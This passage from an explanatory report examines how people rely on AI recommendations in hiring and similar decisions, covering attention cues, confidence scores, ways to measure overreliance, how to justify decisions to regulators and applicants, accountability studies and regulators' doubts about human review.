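| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When the panel was split, people kept more of their own right answers but also rejected more good advice. A unanimous panel had the opposite effects. Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because models that make different mistakes are less likely to all be wrong together, but a false input such as B's grade could still make them all wrong.

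### Cues that direct attention

Software can also suggest what to examine without recommending an answer. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking people whether short texts came from a person or an AI. Each text had a few cues beside it that began "Look for" and named something to check, such as a type of phrasing. When leading language models wrote the cues, 2,452 volunteers were right in only 51.3% of their 21,263 judgements, barely better than guessing.

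The researchers used these judgements to train a simulator that predicts how people will respond to a given text and set of cues. They then trained a language model to write better cues, with a reward based on the simulator's predictions:

$$r = \max\{1 + \log q,\ -5\}$$

Here *q* is the predicted probability that a person who sees the cues will answer correctly. Because of the logarithm, misleading cues lower the reward more than helpful ones raise it. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 0.6 to the reward, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 subtracts 1.6. The full method also penalises long explanations.

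In a randomised trial with 693 people, estimated accuracy was 63.7% with the new cues, which were trained on people's real decisions. It was 55.1% with the best alternative, which was trained on a language model's decisions instead. The training data therefore made a clear difference. But no group worked without cues, so the trial doesn't show how much the cues improved on unaided judgement.

A cue can also hint at an answer. Shu and colleagues found that the same sentence could fit both "look for informal emotive language", which suggests a human author, and "look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts", which suggests an AI. If the software is wrong about a text, its cues may steer people towards the same mistake without stating it. In recruitment, "look for gaps in employment" would be a similar hint. The method also needs thousands of cases with known answers, which few employers have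 for the applicants they turned down.

### When a confidence score helps

Many systems show a confidence score with each recommendation. To help a recruiter decide which recommendations to check, the score has to be lower for wrong advice than for right advice. Software that is right for 80% of applicants could display "80%" beside every name. Each score would be correct as a probability, but it wouldn't help the recruiter choose which files to open.

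Suppose the software marks half of 1,000 recommendations as high confidence, of which 96% are right, and half as low confidence, of which 64% are right. It is right 80% of the time overall, but 180 of its 200 mistakes are in the low-confidence half. A recruiter who catches half the mistakes she reviews and wrongly rejects one in eight good recommendations would gain nothing by reviewing all 1,000, because she would correct 100 mistakes and introduce 100. If she reviewed only the 500 low-confidence recommendations, she would correct 90 mistakes and introduce 40, raising accuracy from 80% to 85%.

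The 20 mistakes in the other half would go through unchecked. Some would probably involve false inputs, since wrongly recording B's grade as 0.9 need not lower the software's confidence in B. People would therefore still need to check the most important facts when confidence is high.

People also have to understand what the score means. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a score near 0% meant that the case was close to the threshold between two answers. The paper acknowledges that participants may have read it as a very low probability that the AI was right. With only two options, that reading would be a reason to pick the opposite answer, even though the AI had little basis for either.

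In their study of similar cases, Cabitza and colleagues left out confidence scores because they suspect that ready answers and probabilities make doctors dependent and erode their skills. They accept that this still needs strong evidence.

### When people simply agree less

A design can reduce overreliance just by making people more suspicious of every recommendation. Suppose a forced pause makes recruiters 10 percentage points less likely to accept any recommendation, and the software is right 80% of the time. In 1,000 cases, they would reject 20 more wrong recommendations and 80 more right ones. If a study reported only overreliance, the pause would look like a success, even though it had lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points.

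Tests of these designs therefore also need to report how often people rejected correct advice. A design helps people distinguish correct from wrong advice better only if it increases their rejection of wrong advice more than their rejection of correct advice.

### What an organisation can measure

An employer can measure overreliance directly by seeding errors, which means adding wrong recommendations to the normal work in cases where the right answer is known. Dratsch and colleagues did this in their mammogram experiment. In live recruitment, a seeded error could deny someone an interview, so the employer should use closed applications or correct each error before anyone acts on it. Seeded errors should also be rarer than in that experiment, or staff will become more alert than usual.

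When errors are rare, it is hard to judge how often an individual accepts them. If a recruiter accepts 8 of 20 deliberately planted errors, her true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 22% and 61%. If a team accepts 80 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 34% to 47%. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) reports that radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 5.9% to 11.8% of cases. Those percentages match one and two cases out of 17, so the best and worst radiologists may differ by a single decision.

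If the software ranks candidates, the employer could place a strong closed application far down the list and record whether anyone opens it. Otherwise, the test would cover only the candidates the software recommends.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject, is easy to measure. A rate near zero over thousands of cases suggests that nobody is really reviewing them, unless the software is almost always right. A higher rate doesn't mean the reviewing is good. Ben and Carla, the recruiters in the earlier example, each overrode 20 of 100 recommendations, but Ben was right ten times and Carla only four.

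The accuracy of overrides is more informative. The employer can compare it with the software's error rate, which is how often someone who overrides at random will be right. The software was wrong 20% of the time, so Carla, who was right in 4 of her 20 overrides, did no better than chance. The employer can also check whether the overrides improve the results. When there are only two options and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, they do so only if more than 50% of them are right.

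Participants in the used-car experiment overrode 30.5% of the AI's recommendations, and about 32% of those overrides were right. The AI was wrong 25% of the time, so participants could tell good advice from bad slightly better than chance. But because most of their overrides were wrong, they would have been more accurate if they had never overridden the AI.

To calculate these figures, the employer needs to know which decisions were right, including those about applicants nobody interviewed. Experienced colleagues could assess a random sample of applications without seeing either the recommendation or her decision. The sample should include recommendations she accepted, because a count of overrides leaves out the mistakes she missed.

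The answers used to score people must also be independent of the software. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* warns that studies can mismeasure reliance on AI if they score people against public labels that no expert has checked, especially when the AI was trained on the same dataset. An employer would make a similar mistake by scoring overrides against the past hiring decisions used to train its software. A recruiter who correctly overrode a recommendation that reflected an old prejudice would then be marked wrong.

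## Justifying the decision to a regulator, a court or the person affected

After choosing B over A, the recruiter may have to defend her choice to A, a regulator or a court. Some people think she must give the reasons that actually led to the choice, while others think she must show that the facts and the rules support it, as a judge does in a written judgment.

### The case for giving the actual reasons

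A reason found after a decision can be convincing even if it played no part in that decision. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, object to post-hoc explanations on this ground and call them "insincere-by-design". They add that two different explanations may fit the same output, in which case the person affected can't tell which one to act on.

Actual reasons also matter for blame, because people usually need to know why someone acted before they can judge whether that person acted wrongly. If the recruiter passed over A because of his age, the fact that B had a better grade is no defence.

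American administrative law has a similar principle. Babic and Cohen cite a 1943 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, under which a court may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. An agency therefore can't defend a badly reasoned decision with a better argument its lawyers thought of later. The rule doesn't bind private employers, but its logic applies to them too, because decision makers who can change their reasons afterwards have less need for good ones when they decide.

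Babic and Cohen's answer, like Rudin's, is to use interpretable models. They think organisations should face any loss of accuracy openly.

### The case for judging the decision by facts and rules

Górski starts from a distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge may begin with a hunch, but nobody asks for a record of the judge's brain activity. The parties receive findings of fact and a legal argument, and they can challenge either. In Górski's view, technical explanations too often resemble the record of brain activity. A borrower who receives a list of weights, for example, has no argument to challenge.

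Courts already use advice they can't fully check. A Polish court that needs specialist knowledge asks an expert witness and rarely departs from the expert's opinion, but it can't simply say that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that refuses credit based on a credit score should likewise set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and the steps from them to the refusal.

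American courts have also accepted secrecy about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when a separate rationale supported the decision. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities had no such rationale and relied on opaque risk scores "because 'computer said so'". The scores contributed to discrimination against families.

Despite the title of his paper, Górski does not want to leave consumers without reasons. He objects to technical explanations as the whole answer.

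The comparison with judges has a weakness, though. A judge's written reasons can hide a prejudice that nobody can examine, whereas an investigator can rerun software with a different age or university and see whether the result changes. Software can also repeat the same prejudice in thousands of cases. A standard based only on the written justification would ignore the evidence from such tests.

Judges may also want to know how an algorithm works for their own purposes. Deeks (2019) points out that a judge who uses a prediction of reoffending in sentencing has to give reasons for the sentence and may worry about reversal on appeal. The judge will find it hard to explain why they accepted the prediction without knowing what it was based on.

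The two positions conflict most when a recruiter accepts the ranking first and looks for reasons later. If she checks the facts, applies the criteria and writes down her reasons before she decides, those reasons can be the ones she acted on and also justify the decision. She would still have to disclose the ranking, because it determined whose files she read.

### Why a sensible-looking reason may not justify a rule

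Suppose a faithful explanation shows that the software gives applicants points for living near the office. A recruiter might find this reasonable, since people with short commutes may stay longer in the job. But the rule could exclude people who can't afford to live nearby, and the employer may never have checked whether distance predicts anything.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, describe intuition as the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a rule and judging it. People read the explanation, find that it makes sense and conclude that the rule is justified. This is a poor test for machine learning, which organisations often value because it finds relationships that defy intuition. How intuitive a rule seems does not reliably show whether it is accurate or fair.

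Selbst and Barocas therefore want explanations of both the model and how developers built it. In the hiring example, an attribution shows that the grade put B ahead. To justify giving grades 20% of the weight, the employer would need to explain who chose that figure, whether grades predict performance in this job, and whom the rule puts at a disadvantage. The recruiter can't find this information in B's file.

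This gap affects much of the field. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most explainability research is meant to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified.

### Whether accountability makes people check

Someone who expects to defend a decision has a reason to examine the advice more carefully. Early research on this used simulated flight tasks. In Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, 80 students monitored gauges and a map, half of them with an automated aid that was right 94% of the time. The aid failed to report six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Six other times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although they knew the other instruments were always accurate.

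In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites this experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance.

The result was weaker with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots in flight scenarios and found that making them accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Only a later analysis found a difference, for pilots who said they felt accountable. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful.

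An explanation might weaken this sense of responsibility. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), asked 200 people recruited online whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw a chart of Shapley values. The researchers had altered some of the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time.

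People who found the AI more transparent also held it more responsible for the outcome, and those who held it more responsible more often changed a right answer to a wrong one. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations shift responsibility towards the AI and so encourage overreliance. The evidence for this conclusion is limited because the researchers assigned only the explanations at random. The correlation between receiving an explanation and holding the AI responsible was 0.10, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. Participants also rated responsibility after finishing the task, so those who had followed the AI more often may have given it more credit or blame as a result.

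### When other people can see the reliance

Being answerable for accuracy differs from being answerable for how often one follows the software. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, separated the two in a field experiment with 450 freelancers on the job platform Upwork. The freelancers sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories with advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist then scored the freelancers, and higher scores improved their chances of further work at double the pay.

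The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Share of disagreements in which they switched | 64% | 56% |
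| Accuracy before the advice | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The small difference in accuracy before workers received the advice was not statistically significant. Workers whose reliance was visible did not become better at choosing which advice to reject. Their results were about the same as if they had followed the AI as often as the other workers did and then overridden some of its answers at random. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their good record did not help.

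Almog's model of the workers' choice shows why accuracy falls. Let *p* be a worker's confidence in her own answer and κ the chance that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches when *p* is below κ. If she expects a penalty for relying on AI, she switches only when

$$p < \kappa - \lambda$$

where λ is the size of that penalty compared with the reward for accuracy. When some of the workers later scored one another, they took off 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of reliance and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. That makes λ about 0.36. A worker who expected to be scored this way would keep any answer she was more than 49% sure of, even though the AI was right 85% of the time.

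These were paid workers doing their usual kind of job, but nobody's interview or loan depended on the images. No worker was more accurate than the AI before seeing its advice, so extra overrides were likely to add errors. With a less accurate AI, the same reluctance to follow its advice could have prevented mistakes.

The experiment is another reason for employers to judge recruiters by whether their overrides were right rather than by how often they override. A recruiter who knows that her manager dislikes a low override rate can raise it by rejecting good recommendations.

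### Who is liable

A recruiter can't pass legal liability to the software, even though she may feel that it shares the responsibility. Matschak and colleagues note that current legal systems do not recognise AI as able to bear legal responsibility. People and organisations face the claims instead. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an American age discrimination case over the automatic rejection of applicants. Vendors can face complaints too. The American Civil Liberties Union filed one in 2024 alleging race and disability discrimination in a vendor's hiring assessments.

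Neither case establishes what happens to a professional who only took advice from software. She could be at fault for following a ranking that the file contradicted, or for overriding one that later proved right. A settlement sets no precedent on either question. In both situations, a record of what she knew and checked at the time would help her.

### Two notes for the file

Suppose the recruiter can invite only one of the two applicants and chooses B. Her first option is to copy the software's explanation into the file:

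> Selected B. Score 0.79, against 0.73 for A. Grade (+0.08) and skills (+0.03) favoured B. Experience (−0.05) favoured A.

Her second option is to record the decision as her own:

> The hiring manager set three criteria before we advertised: experience, skills and degree grade. The grade counts because the job involves statistics that the degree covers. The software ranked B first and A second out of 120 applicants. I read the top 15 files and did not open the rest. Transcripts and the universities' marking scales confirm both grades. Employment certificates confirm eight years' experience for B and nine for A. I could not confirm the software's skills ratings, so I left them out. B still leads, by 0.58 to 0.55. A has one more year of experience, but both have far more than the five years we asked for. I therefore agree with the ranking. I wrote this on 3 March, before I invited B.

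If A appeals, the two notes answer different questions.

| Question on appeal | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| What put B ahead in the software's ranking? | The grade, then skills | Not stated, unless she attaches the attributions |
| Was B's grade correct? | No answer | Yes, according to the transcript and marking scale |
| Why did the grade count? | No answer | The job involves statistics |
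| Do grades predict performance in this job? | No answer | No answer |
| Did anyone consider A's greater experience? | The software did | The recruiter did, and gives her reason for not preferring A |
| Why did the applicant in 60th place miss out? | No answer | Nobody opened the file |
| Does the software disadvantage older people? | No answer | No answer |

The first note would read the same if the software had converted B's grade wrongly. The recruiter could not honestly have written the second note in that case, because she would have seen the mistake from the marking scale. But the second note needs the attributions attached, because without them A can't see how the software treated his data. He may have a right to know this if the ranking was in effect the decision.

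The second note is also easier to fake. A recruiter who accepted the ranking without reading anything could write the same words after A complained, or have a language model write them. Górski thinks language models could draft justifications for lenders, supported by rules from experts, but warns that they can present false information as fact. An employer can make faking harder by saving the transcripts with the note and keeping the software's log of which files she opened and when, so that a regulator can compare her account with the evidence.

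Writing such a note might also make her check more carefully. Matschak and colleagues suggest that software should make people justify any change of mind prompted by an explanation, but they did not test this. She would not have time to write a note, or to record an answer before seeing the advice, for every applicant. A note about A and B can't justify the result for the 105 applicants whose files she never opened.

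### What job seekers value

Applicants care about more than the reasons they receive. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each they would rather be evaluated by. The systems' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature raised the chance that a participant chose a system.

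| Feature | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
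| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants valued an appeal about as much when the system's error rate was 30% as when it was 10%, with a difference of less than three percentage points. If they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher rate. They may want someone to hear their case whether or not it changes the result. Wang and colleagues also allow for other explanations, such as doubts that appeals would work in a system that makes so many errors.

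Participants preferred a system in which a human decides after seeing the AI's suggestions to one in which a human sees only the applicants the AI lets through, but the gap was just three points. The difference between the systems matters more than that gap suggests, because in the second one no human sees the applicants the AI rejects.

The choices were hypothetical, every feature was free, and participants could not refuse both systems. The descriptions did not specify what a "meaningful" explanation contained or how careful the human review would be. The results therefore show that job seekers want a person involved, but not that they would be satisfied with a recruiter who approves whatever the software recommends.

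### Regulators' doubts about human review

Some financial regulators have begun to question how much protection a human reviewer provides. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important than human review. In June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic", according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

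Banks had made a similar point earlier. At meetings described in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants thought it was becoming impractical to understand how a complex model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted risk management to focus more on testing and monitoring whole systems and limiting what those systems can do.

Ruta Merkeviciute, the European Banking Authority's head of digital finance, said that when banks use AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at several points in the process (*Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, The Business Times, May 2026). She also thought that more complex models need more human control, so that banks can explain the outcomes to regulators.

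The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the regulators had different uses of AI in mind. Breeden was discussing agents that make payments or trade too fast for a person to follow, while a loan officer can read an applicant's file before the bank refuses the loan. The FSB's own guidance allows for both. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, it identifies six forms of human oversight, starting with a person approving every decision, and advises institutions to choose among them based on the risk, autonomy and explainability of each use.

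A recruiter's work is closer to the loan officer's. She can find an incorrect grade, hear an applicant's objection and change the result. Testing the whole system would not do that for A. But she can't discover from two files that the software ranks older applicants too low, and she didn't choose the product or its weights, so the employer has to answer for those.
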